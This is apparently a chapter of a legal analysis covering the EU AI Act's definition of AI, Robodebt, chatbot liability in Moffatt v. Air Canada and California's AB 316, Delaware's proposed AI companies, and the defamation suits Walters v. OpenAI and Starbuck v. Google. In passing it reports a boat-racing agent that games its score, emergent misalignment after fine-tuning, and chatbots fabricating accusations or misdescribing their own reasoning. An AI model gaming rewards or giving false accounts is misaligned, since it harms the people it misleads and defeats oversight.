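The table applies the main elements to four programs. The fitted regression is the loan model from the first section.

| Program | Adaptiveness in use | Objective | Inference | AI system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculator | none | explicit: compute the tax due | none, since people wrote every rule | no |
| Chess program with hand-written scoring | none | explicit: reach a high-scoring position | arguably, by searching through moves | no, according to the Commission |
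| Regression fitted to loan decisions | none after fitting | explicit: the smallest squared error | yes, from six files | unclear |
| Large language model | optional | partly implicit | yes, from a vast quantity of text | yes |

All four can produce an answer that nobody specified in advance, so they all have enough autonomy.

A language model clearly fits the EU AI Act's definition of AI. The Commission gives learning to predict the next token, a small piece of text, as an example of machine learning, and it counts text from such models as content, one of the outputs listed in the definition. A tax calculator almost as clearly falls outside the definition, because it follows fixed rules and a programmer could point to the law behind each one. The Commission calls this basic data processing and gives ordinary spreadsheets as an example.

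The tax calculator becomes harder to classify as it grows. If a firm adds several hundred rules written by tax lawyers, and the program works through them to advise people on which country they should pay tax in, it looks a lot like an expert system. The Commission treats early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI, although doctors supplied their knowledge. Later in the same document, it mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how these differ from the ones it counts as AI. It also lists sorting among the operations that AI systems use to reason, but then gives sorting a database as an example of basic data processing.

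The distinction cannot rest on an expert system combining its rules in ways the experts never traced, because the programmers of Horizon, an accounting system, had not traced all of its combinations either.

The chess program uses minimax, a method that searches ahead on the assumption that the opponent will make the best reply. Suppose it has two possible moves. After the first, the opponent can reach a position worth either +3 or −2 to the program, and after the second, one worth +1 or 0. The program takes the lower score for each move, −2 and 0, and plays the second move because 0 is higher. People wrote the search procedure and the scoring formula, but nobody chose the move, and the programmer may not be good enough at chess to have found it.

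The Commission excludes a chess program that uses minimax because it can assess positions without learning from data. This reason is weak, because logic-based systems count as AI and don't need to learn from data either. The Commission also lists "search and optimisation methods", which include minimax, among the techniques that make a system AI.

The result at least fits the specification claim. On the Commission's approach, Samuel's checkers program would have met the definition once it learned its weights from past games, but not if Samuel had fixed them by hand, even though it chose moves by much the same procedure either way.

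### The regression that might not count

The Commission's treatment of regression has caused most of the trouble. It excludes from the definition systems that improve or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". (Logistic regression resembles the loan model but produces a probability.) A lender could read this as excluding all regression. It could also point out that the Commission excludes any program whose performance "a basic statistical learning rule" can match. It could add that long use suggests a method is only basic data processing, and that the loan model's method was published in 1805.

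The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, rejected this reading in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). It argued that the Commission had excluded regression only where a system uses it to speed up another calculation. The Commission's examples, such as faster weather simulations and satellite bandwidth allocation, support that view. The Commission also contrasted improving a system's computational performance with adjusting its "decision making models", which suggests that the exclusion doesn't cover a lender's model, since that model makes decisions about people.

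ICCL probably has the better argument. The Commission describes supervised learning as learning from examples that people have labelled. The loan model fits this description exactly, with the officers' decisions as the labels. The Act also names credit scoring as a high-risk use, and lenders have long built credit scores with logistic regression. Legislators who singled out credit scoring are unlikely to have meant to exclude one of the most common ways of doing it.

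Critics also objected to the Commission's reasons. Under recital 12, inference goes beyond basic data processing by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling". ICCL thought that any one of these took a system beyond basic processing, and that the Commission therefore contradicted the recital when it wrote that some methods infer and are still basic. Linklaters (2025), a law firm, said that how long a method had been in use was hardly a principled test. *How many neurons must a system compute before you can call it ‘AI’?* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, complained that the Commission was defining AI by "how complicated it appears" rather than by what it does.

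If regression is outside the definition, the refused applicant in the loan example loses the Act's protection because the lender used an old method. There is some case for treating simple models more leniently, since their mistakes are easier to find, but that did not help this applicant.

Linklaters thought the grey area might not matter much in practice, and the Commission expects that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act. The grey area is a greater concern in lending, insurance and welfare, where simple models are common and the Act's duties are heaviest. DLA Piper reported in June 2026 that financial firms were still struggling to work out which of their systems were AI. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, was still opposing suggestions that regression fell outside the high-risk rules, according to CADE's *CDT Europe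 calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much damage a program can do even when people wrote all its rules. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used it to look for welfare overpayments. People's benefits depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office usually supplied their annual income. The scheme divided that figure by the number of fortnights and compared the average with what they had reported.

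Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and then loses her job. She receives benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. Her A$13,000 for the year averages A$500 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar above A$100 (a simplified version of the real rule), she appears to have been overpaid A$200 every fortnight she was out of work. The government demands A$2,600, though she owes nothing. She may have to find payslips from years ago to prove it, much as the sub-postmasters had to explain shortfalls that Horizon had falsely recorded.

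In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before it began, that averaging did not fit the legislation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

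The belief that a machine only does what it was programmed to do was about as true of Robodebt as it can be of any program. The debts followed from a formula that officials had chosen, and the officials wanted it to produce debts, even if they did not want false ones. This protected nobody and only made it easier to establish afterwards who was responsible.

A European Robodebt would probably fall outside the AI Act. Under the Act, AI systems are high-risk if public authorities use them to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" essential benefits. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) makes clear that this includes later checks that leave someone having to repay money. But the high-risk rules apply only to AI systems, which probably excludes Robodebt because people wrote its formula. The Commission also treats predicting from a simple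 average as too basic to be AI, and averaging was the flaw in Robodebt. An agency that replaced the formula with a learned model would have more duties under the Act, even if the model made far fewer mistakes.

The Commission does not always seem to consider the boundary. One of its draft examples of a high-risk system is a tutoring platform that combines student ratings, completed lessons and punctuality into a score, and suspends any tutor who stays below four out of five for three weeks. Another example is a system that matches applicants to training places by "predefined eligibility criteria". Either system might contain a learned model, but neither description requires one, and the Commission apparently chose both for their effects on people.

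The EU's General Data Protection Regulation offers some protection from rule-based programs. It restricts decisions that a computer makes without human involvement if they significantly affect someone, whatever kind of software the computer uses. The protection would be weaker if an official approved each decision with one click.

### Why learned systems may need their own rules

The best case for the EU's approach is that learned systems go wrong in ways that ordinary programs don't. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, vulnerability to attack and a lack of transparency among the risks "inherent to AI systems". Some of these are clearly not unique to AI, since Horizon, an ordinary program, was also inaccurate and far from transparent. But the argument is strong for unpredictable behaviour. A lawyer could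 tell from Robodebt's formula that it was unlawful, but could not have told from GPT-4o's stored values that training on bad car advice would make it suggest robbing a bank.

Developers of learned systems therefore need duties that would make little sense for the maker of a tax calculator, such as checking training data for bias. Extending those duties to all software would burden companies whose programs have no training data to check.

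This doesn't justify using one definition for every duty in the Act. High-risk systems must also keep records and allow a person to override them, and public authorities must assess how some of these systems could affect people's rights. Robodebt's victims needed these protections as much as people assessed by a neural network do. It would make more sense to apply the duties about data to systems that learn from data, and the duties about records and oversight to any program that makes serious decisions about people.

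California takes a similar approach in employment. State civil rights rules in force since October 2025 define an automated-decision system as a computational process that makes or helps make decisions about matters such as hiring and promotion, whether or not it uses AI. The definition can therefore cover a fixed rule that rejects anyone with a two-year gap in their work history, as well as a learned model.

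### Regulating verbs

Casey and Lemley (2020), in *You Might Be a Robot*, go further and doubt that a right definition of robots or AI exists. They argue that the technology changes so quickly that even a careful definition soon covers too much, too little or the wrong things. For example, US vehicle safety standards were written for human drivers and might therefore keep self-driving cars off the road even if they drive better than people. Insurance Journal's *How Laws Will Tell Humans From Robots Is No Joke* (2019), a column about their work, mentions a 1980s statute on "federal interest computers" that came to cover refrigerators.

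Their main advice is to regulate behaviour instead of things, or "verbs, not nouns". Where the law must distinguish robots from people or simpler machines, they want courts to do so case by case, using six criteria based on how the thing functions. If a written definition is unavoidable, they want regulators to write it and treat it as temporary.

The first piece of advice suits Robodebt well. A law forbidding agencies to demand repayment based on estimated income would have applied equally to a formula, a neural network and a clerk working by hand, so nobody would have needed to ask whether the program could infer.

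It is harder to follow for duties that apply before any harm occurs. A developer has to know before release whether it must test its system, so a court's decision several years later comes too late. Lawmakers could still define these duties with a verb, applying them to anyone who fits a system to data and uses it to make decisions about people. That would plainly cover the loan model and leave out the chess program. It would also leave out expert systems, which the EU's legislators wanted to include. To include them, legislators would have to justify treating a doctor's written rules differently from an accountant's.

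The EU has moved away from the advice about temporary definitions. The Commission could have updated the 2021 list itself, but changing Article 3(1) takes new legislation. When legislators passed the Digital Omnibus in July 2026, they rewrote the definition of a "safety component" and postponed the high-risk rules, but did not change the definition of AI.

American law uses both the older and the newer OECD wording. Congress has kept the older phrase, "human-defined objectives", in its 2020 definition, and the federal judges' committee used it in its redraft of Rule 707. A 2025 Texas law follows the newer wording, referring to "any explicit or implicit objective", and California's AB 316 uses similar language. Under the older wording, a defendant could try arguing that its system is not legally AI because it picked up an objective that no human defined. The argument would probably fail, since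 people set the training goal, but it doesn't arise under the newer definitions.

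## Moffatt v. Air Canada, California's AB 316 and the defence that the AI acted alone

A company facing liability for a computer's mistake may want to argue that the machine acted on its own, contrary to the old belief that a machine only does what it was programmed to do. Lawyers usually illustrate this defence with Moffatt v. Air Canada, a Canadian dispute over two plane tickets, although Air Canada may never have put the argument that way.

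### The chatbot and the bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt looked for flights from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page where the airline said it did not give the discount after travel.

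Moffatt flew both ways at full price, applied for the discount within a week of asking, and did not get it. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's small-claims tribunal without a lawyer.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He found this argument remarkable and answered that the chatbot was just part of the website, so it made no difference whether the wrong information came from a chatbot or a static page.

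The phrase "separate legal entity" was therefore Rivers's paraphrase, but people have since repeated it as the airline's own words. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill meant to stop such arguments, quotes a BBC article that makes this mistake. Air Canada's actual argument, which compared the chatbot to a human representative, was broader and even less promising, because companies are generally liable for what their representatives tell customers at work.

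Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made a misleading statement, and that reasonable reliance on it caused a loss. The duty came from the commercial relationship. The reliance was reasonable because customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. Rivers also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price.

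The tribunal member's reasoning is least developed on carelessness. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but he did not identify a precaution it had missed. The airline had told him nothing about how the chatbot worked, so he had no evidence of testing to weigh. His approach is fair when a defendant offers no such evidence, but it would be less helpful in a case against a company that could show it had tested its chatbot on 10,000 questions and corrected the errors it found. Treating every wrong answer as careless would, in effect, make that company strictly liable.

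The decision doesn't establish that the chatbot was a learned system. Moffatt used it about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many customer-service chatbots still gave answers that employees had written. If someone at Air Canada wrote the sentence about 90 days, the specification claim is true and the case resembles one about a misprinted leaflet. Rivers could leave this open because he looked at the website as a customer would.

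He awarded C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The fares and taxes he listed actually give damages of C$670.88. He made two slips of $10, both at Moffatt's expense.)

### What California's legislators banned

California's legislators cited *Moffatt* when they considered AB 316, although a small-claims decision does not bind other courts, either in its own country or abroad. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. The section has three subdivisions and took effect on 1 January 2026.

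Subdivision (a) defines AI in almost the same words as the OECD's newer definition, as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. A chatbot that only recites scripted answers probably falls outside this definition, so the law might not have covered Air Canada's chatbot. This gap seems harmless, because a company whose employees wrote every answer can hardly claim that the chatbot acted alone.

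Subdivision (b) applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that the plaintiff blames for a harm. The defendant may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law firm Baker Botts reads this as covering the whole supply chain, from the developer of the underlying model to the business that offers it to customers. The word "used" might also cover a private person who has an AI agent do her shopping.

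Under subdivision (c), defendants may still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability. They may also offer evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity", so that a jury can divide the blame by percentage, as the jury did in *Benavides*.

The legislators accepted that machines can do things their programmers did not choose. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a system that Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was training to play a boat-racing game. The system learned to drive in circles, hitting other boats and catching fire, because this scored more points than finishing the race. The committee still concluded that AI systems are tools, and that a court only has to decide which people or companies should answer for them. It slightly overstated its case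 by writing that such systems can produce outputs "not pre-determined by inputs", since the boat's route followed from the code, the stored values and the state of the game, even though nobody had chosen it.

The bill's sponsors wanted the companies that build and use AI to be more careful. In its *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter to the governor, the Children's Advocacy Institute argued that companies would have little reason to take care if they could blame the machine, and that victims would get nothing, because an AI system has no insurance or bank account. The institute also expected a ban on this defence to reduce litigation, since rich technology companies could spend years arguing over whether the machine was to blame. It compared AI to a dangerous dog, whose negligent owner can't blame the dog. The comparison is apt, since nobody writes a dog's behaviour either, but it would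 also support a stricter rule than the sponsors needed. California makes dog owners pay for bites even if they were not negligent, and AB 316 doesn't impose that kind of liability for AI.

TechNet, a trade group, nevertheless feared that the bill would create strict liability by removing arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error. Chamber of Progress, another industry group, complained that legislators were restricting defences before anyone had settled when plaintiffs could sue. By June 2025 TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had a narrower objection. They said they understood the bill's purpose but worried that judges would exclude any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or other people's fault.

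Subdivision (c) preserves those three matters. It was not in the version of the bill that the Senate committee analysed in June. By September, the Children's Advocacy Institute was reporting that Senate amendments had removed the opposition and that the legislature had passed the bill unanimously.

The opponents therefore got most of what they wanted, and the bill's supporters eliminated a defence that defendants had hardly ever tried. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had used it successfully. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the defence theoretical and doubted that it would work.

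### A tool-hire company and its chatbot

Suppose a tool-hire company in Fresno puts a chatbot on its website, using a language model licensed from an outside developer. A customer who has hired a petrol generator asks whether she can run it in her garage with the door half open. The chatbot tells her this is fine. She gets carbon monoxide poisoning and sues the hire company and the developer for negligence.

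| The hire company's argument | Can it use the argument? |
|---|---|
| The chatbot came up with the answer by itself, so the company isn't responsible | No |
| The company could not see inside the developer's model, so the answer wasn't the company's doing | No |
| The company had tested the chatbot on 500 safety questions without finding an error | Yes, to show reasonable care |
| The customer had started the generator before she asked | Yes, on causation |
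| The developer had changed the model that week without telling anyone | Yes, on the developer's fault |
| The customer ignored a warning printed on the generator | Yes, on her own fault |
| No reasonable company would have expected such an answer | Yes, on foreseeability |

The company might also say that it set up the chatbot only to discuss prices. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wondered whether owners would argue that a rogue AI had acted outside its authority, as employers sometimes argue about employees. Subdivision (b) probably rules out this defence. But if the company had tried to stop the chatbot from answering safety questions, it could use that as evidence of care.

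The ban might prevent defendants from reducing the customer's damages by shifting fault to the chatbot. Suppose her pain and suffering is worth $100,000. In California, each defendant pays only its own percentage of this kind of loss. If the jury assigns 50% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the hire company and 20% to the customer, she receives $80,000. If the jury could instead assign 40% to the chatbot, 25% to the developer, 15% to the hire company and 20% to the customer, she would receive only $40,000. She could not collect the chatbot's $40,000 share, because a program has no assets. California judges would probably never have allowed this, but now plaintiffs don't have to argue about it.

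The ban may have more effect on contracts than on verdicts. The hire company must defend an answer from a model it did not build and may barely understand, so it will want the developer to promise to cover such claims. Baker Botts also advises companies to keep records of testing, monitoring and human oversight, because their remaining defences depend on those records. The records would also help plaintiffs if they showed that a company had seen a problem and ignored it.

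### Foreseeability as the same argument in other words

The argument that no reasonable company would have expected the chatbot's answer sounds much like the argument that the chatbot acted alone. Before the amendments, the California Assembly's Judiciary Committee predicted that defendants would argue that their AI had acted unforeseeably, "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose" (quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection). But the final text expressly protects evidence about foreseeability, so a court is unlikely to exclude it because of the Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier version.

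The two arguments still differ, because autonomy is a claim about the machine, whereas foreseeability depends on what a reasonable company would have known from its tests, its customers' complaints and published research. A judge could therefore ask what evidence the company has that the harm was unforeseeable. If the company argues only that learned systems are unpredictable, it is repeating the banned argument in other words.

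The hire company would probably lose on foreseeability even with better evidence. *Hughes* requires only that the general kind of harm be foreseeable, and it was, because chatbots are well known for giving confident wrong answers and customers who hire generators ask questions about them.

The defence is much stronger when the kind of harm is new. Suppose a company had fine-tuned a chatbot on insecure code in early 2024, before researchers had reported emergent misalignment, and the chatbot had then given a customer malicious medical advice. The company could fairly argue that no reasonable developer would have expected this. Section 1714.46 would allow that argument, and the customer might recover no damages for negligence.

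In cases like this, AB 316 leaves the responsibility gap roughly unchanged. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, admitted that it would not make a plaintiff's case easier to prove. Compensating people for unforeseeable harms would require strict liability or an insurance fund, and California's legislators created neither.

Causation leaves a similar opening, because a defendant can sometimes escape liability when someone else's independent and unforeseeable act came between its carelessness and the injury. A company that claims its own AI was that someone else is surely making the argument that subdivision (b) forbids. It could still show that a hacker had altered the chatbot's answers, because a hacker is another person.

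### Giving the machine a legal identity

In a 1979 training manual quoted by Baker Botts, IBM reasoned that a computer must never make a management decision because nobody can hold it accountable. Officials in Delaware, where more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated, want to find out what happens if computers make such decisions and are held accountable for them.

In July, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) described a plan for a new legal entity, the artificial intelligence company (AIC), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. An AIC would have an AI agent as its manager and a single owner, called the member. It could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Delaware would test AICs in a supervised 30-month programme, and officials could shut down any that misbehaved. Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, would help run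 the programme, and Nay's company, Norm Ai, leads the partnership developing it. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* called this joint authorship "the catch".

Their best argument is that AI agents are already doing business and a victim needs somebody to sue. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee that proposed the legislation, said no one is clearly accountable when an agent's transactions go wrong (Spotlight Delaware, 2026). An AIC would at least be a named defendant with money set aside and a record of its manager's actions. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez add that if the United States gives these businesses no lawful way to operate, they will move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. Delaware also has a financial interest, since company taxes and fees supply about a third of its revenue.

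The plan has another advantage, which its supporters have emphasized less. Under the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill from June, a court would presume that an AI agent knows any fact it holds or can derive from its training, and that it intended its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences.

If an AIC had run the learned trading system that replaced Boonen's program in the *Quoine* example, a judge would not have to decide which engineer counted as the programmer. She could presume that the system, and therefore the company, knew whatever the trading records showed about who accepts an offer at 250 times the market price. This approach is neater than any the Singapore judges had. But a model trained on much of the internet can derive a great many facts, and the drafters do not explain how a company could rebut the presumption.

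### The objection that personality is a shield

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the main case against legal personality for AI in 2017, when European politicians were discussing whether robots could become "electronic persons". They warned that people would use electronic persons as liability shields, keeping the benefits of a machine while it took on the legal responsibility. A victim would be left suing something that feels no punishment and may have no money. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted a similar warning from the legal scholar Michael Duffy in its analysis of AB 316.

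John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the principal drafter of Delaware's bill, told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield was the incentive for companies to take part, and compared it with the protection that owners of any limited liability company have. The comparison is fair up to a point, since the law already protects investors from a failed company's debts. But an ordinary company also has human managers and employees, who can be personally liable if they carelessly injure somebody. An AIC's manager is software, so the victim may have one fewer person to sue.

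The draft limits the member's protection from liability. The member remains liable for its own conduct, which should include carelessly choosing or training the agent. It is also liable if it uses the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law", which the draft defines broadly enough to include violations the member should have known about. The member can also lose protection if the AIC had too little capital when the harm happened.

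How much protection is left depends on two provisions of the draft that appear to conflict. Suppose Delaware sets the minimum capital at $250,000, and an AIC with $500,000 in cash and no debts runs a delivery robot that injures a passer-by, whom a court awards $2 million. One provision shields the member from the AIC's debts, so the passer-by would get at most $500,000. The other requires the member to keep adding money so that the AIC's assets exceed its debts plus the minimum capital, and lets creditors enforce this duty. Read literally, the second provision would cost the member a little over $1.75 million, and the shield would give very little protection. Until the drafters resolve this conflict, it is unclear how far the objection applies.

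The objection is stronger for the passer-by than for the AIC's trading partners. During the trial, an AIC could do its test business only with other companies and organisations, and would have to tell them about the shield in advance. A business that didn't like the risk could ask for a guarantee or go elsewhere. The passer-by had no such choice, so requiring AICs to carry liability insurance, as drivers do, would help her more than a presumption about what the robot intended.

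*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reported that nobody had introduced the bill in Delaware's legislature as of 19 November 2026, and that the bill would exempt many of the programme's records from the state's freedom of information law. In October, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, had asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

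Legal personality could also weaken AB 316. An AIC's member, if sued in California, could not argue that its AI had acted autonomously, but it could blame the AIC, because subdivision (c) lets a defendant argue that any other "entity" was at fault, and an AIC would be one. If Delaware eventually let AICs deal with consumers, an airline could put its chatbot in one and correctly call it a separate legal entity, which Air Canada's chatbot was not.

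## Walters v. OpenAI, Starbuck v. Google and false statements nobody wrote

Jake Moffatt won because an airline had been careless about what its chatbot told customers. Carelessness is usually not enough when a well-known American sues over a false statement about himself. He must show that somebody published the statement knowing it was false or seriously doubting it was true, and there may be no such person when a chatbot composed it.

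### Actual malice

In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court held that a public official can win a defamation case only by proving "actual malice". Later decisions extended the rule to other public figures. A defendant acts with actual malice if it knows that a statement is false or recklessly disregards whether it is. Recklessness means being highly aware that the statement is probably false. Despite its name, actual malice has little to do with spite. The plaintiff must prove it with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. Private individuals can generally win by proving negligence.

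The Court wanted to protect people who make honest mistakes when arguing about public affairs. Justice Clarence Thomas has long wanted to revisit the rule. But Techdirt reported that in the summer of 2026 the Court declined to hear the lawyer Alan Dershowitz's challenge to it.

Actual malice is close to a legal test for the intent claim. Proving the causal claim doesn't help meet that test, and even proving the specification claim isn't enough, since a reporter who writes a false sentence believing it to be true has not acted with actual malice.

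*Sullivan* gives companies a further protection. The newspaper's own files contained articles that would have exposed errors in the advertisement it printed, but the Court held that this did not prove the newspaper knew about the errors. The plaintiff had to show that the people responsible for publishing the advertisement knew. This requirement is stricter than the approach in *Bockhorst*, where the court treated the claims staff's knowledge as the insurer's. Under the same reasoning as *Sullivan*, if a chatbot produces a man's correct biography one day and a false one the next, the correct version does not prove that the developer knew the other was false.

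### A summary with one reader

In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. According to the summary, the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters had nothing to do with the suit. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and Walters was one of its spokesmen, so Riehl was unlikely to believe the summary. Within 90 minutes he had confirmed that it was false.

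Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial, on three independent grounds. She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact, that Walters could not show fault, and that he had admitted the summary did him no harm (Lambert, *Defamation in the AI Age*, 2025).

The first ground depended heavily on disclaimers. OpenAI told users in its terms to check what ChatGPT wrote, and Riehl knew from experience that it could produce "flat-out fictional responses". The lawsuit was also too recent for the model to know about. Eric Goldman observed in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on his blog, that if disclaimers like these are enough to defeat liability, there is no point in bringing such cases. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation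 liability*, expects the reasoning to become harder to sustain as people rely more on AI. It already looks weak for a reader who knows nothing about the subject, because a warning that covers every answer doesn't help her identify the false ones.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT when it knew that the model would sometimes make things up. Cason answered that this would be strict liability, because any developer running a large language model would be liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently, and he had not challenged OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts to reduce errors "industry-leading". Goldman noted that a company of OpenAI's size more or less sets the industry standard by which a court judges it.

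Cason also treated Walters as a public figure, at least on this subject, so to win he had to prove actual malice, not just negligence. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, she found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had "any way of knowing" that this summary would probably be false. OpenAI had argued that nobody there knew of the summary before Riehl saw it.

That is surely true, and it would be true of nearly everything ChatGPT writes. A law clinic at New York University filed a brief in the case. In NYU Engelberg Center's *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You're a Criminal. Can You Sue?*, the clinic warned that this focus on the moment of publication could leave people with no remedy even when a model keeps repeating the same accusation and the company knows about it.

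That problem did not arise in Walters's case, because it involved one summary and one sceptical reader. His lawyer said after the ruling that they were considering their options, but Tedone's review of the case in July 2026 mentions no appeal.

### Twenty-two outputs and two letters

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, has a much stronger claim about what Google knew. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) sets out his allegations, which she had to accept as true at that stage of the case.

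In December 2023 Starbuck found that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. He complained on X, tagging Google's chief executive, and a Google employee emailed him the same day. Two months later she wrote that she had tried and failed to help, and had resigned. Google merged Bard into its newer chatbot, Gemini, that month.

Starbuck's claim rests on 22 outputs from Google's AI systems, dated between 14 August and 17 October 2025. Bard's earlier statements are only background in Adams's opinion, although Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) treats them as the ones he is suing over. The 22 outputs falsely described him as a sexual abuser with a criminal record, referred to an ex-wife who does not exist, and stated that he had shot a man in the leg. Four placed him at the US Capitol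 riot on 6 January 2021. Google does not argue that any of this is true.

Starbuck wrote to Google on 31 July and 12 August, and both letters reached its legal department. The first five outputs date from 14 August.

Google asked the Delaware Superior Court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had not identified who received the outputs, that disclaimers warned users about errors, and that he had not alleged facts showing actual malice. The letters had gone to lawyers rather than engineers, and the complaint did not describe their contents. On 24 July 2026 Adams rejected every argument. She pointed out that Google had not produced the letters either, and she was not convinced that the legal department had no responsibility for policing the outputs, since managing such a system is "certainly a team effort". *Walters* did not help Google, because Cason had ruled after both sides gathered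 evidence, and nobody had warned OpenAI beforehand.

The decision is weaker evidence of who will win than the headlines suggested. In Delaware, a claim survives a motion to dismiss if success is reasonably conceivable, which Adams described as a test of possibility and not probability. Federal courts require more. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion between the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer, lists Delaware's "unusually permissive pleading rules" among its topics. Google had also assumed, for this motion only, that an AI system's output can be defamatory.

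Adams was perhaps too generous on one point, even by that standard. She thought the letters might have identified the same 22 statements, but the letters predate all of them. At most, they could have described earlier versions of the same accusations. Starbuck now has to prove what the letters contained, who read them and what those people could have done.

### The chatbot's account of its own design

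The complaint also relies on two statements that Google's AI generated about itself. The first was that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whose politics Google's executives disliked, including Starbuck. The second was that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users.

Google objected that Starbuck was calling the system a habitual source of falsehoods while asking the court to believe its statements that Google had built it to defame him. Adams refused to assume that those statements were also false. She would not rule out, without evidence, that the system could "review and understand its own programming" and that its statements were accurate. She called the theory sensational but let it stand.

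When Starbuck sued, Volokh had dismissed such "admissions" as red herrings in *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). He did not think a chatbot's statements about the facts or the law were evidence of either.

He is right about the statement on bias. Suppose one developer deliberately trains a model to smear a man, and another ends up with the same stored values by accident. Asked "Did your makers do this on purpose?", both models will give the same answer if they receive the same prompt and any random numbers the program uses are also the same. That answer will be wrong for one of them. The developer's purpose affects the output only through the code, the stored values and the input, so unless one of these contains a record of that purpose, the model has no basis for reporting it.

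The figure of 2,843,917 has a similar weakness. A language model ordinarily can't access records of what it has written to other people. Google could have connected it to such records, but that would be odd for a public chatbot. The number looks authoritative because it is exact, but a model can generate seven digits as easily as one.

Research on models from the same period gives some support to each side. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Later that year, Lindsey planted concepts in the internal activity of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, which detected and named them only about 20%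 of the time under the best conditions he tried.

*Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley et al., 2025) found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code would describe their own code as insecure, although no training example had described it that way. Models can therefore sometimes report their own tendencies, but Starbuck needs a report of why Google's staff gave the model its tendency, if they did.

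In response to Starbuck's suit, Google said that users can prompt chatbots into making misleading statements, according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*. Nobody has yet shown that this happened in Starbuck's case, but OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o shows that a model may readily agree with a user who already suspects the worst.

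The Capitol riot accusation counts against deliberate bias. Starbuck had sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot made the same false claim, and the two sides settled that August. If deliberate bias had produced the claim, two rival companies would have had to build in the same bias. It seems much more likely that both models picked up similar associations, or that Google's system drew on news reports of the suit against Meta.

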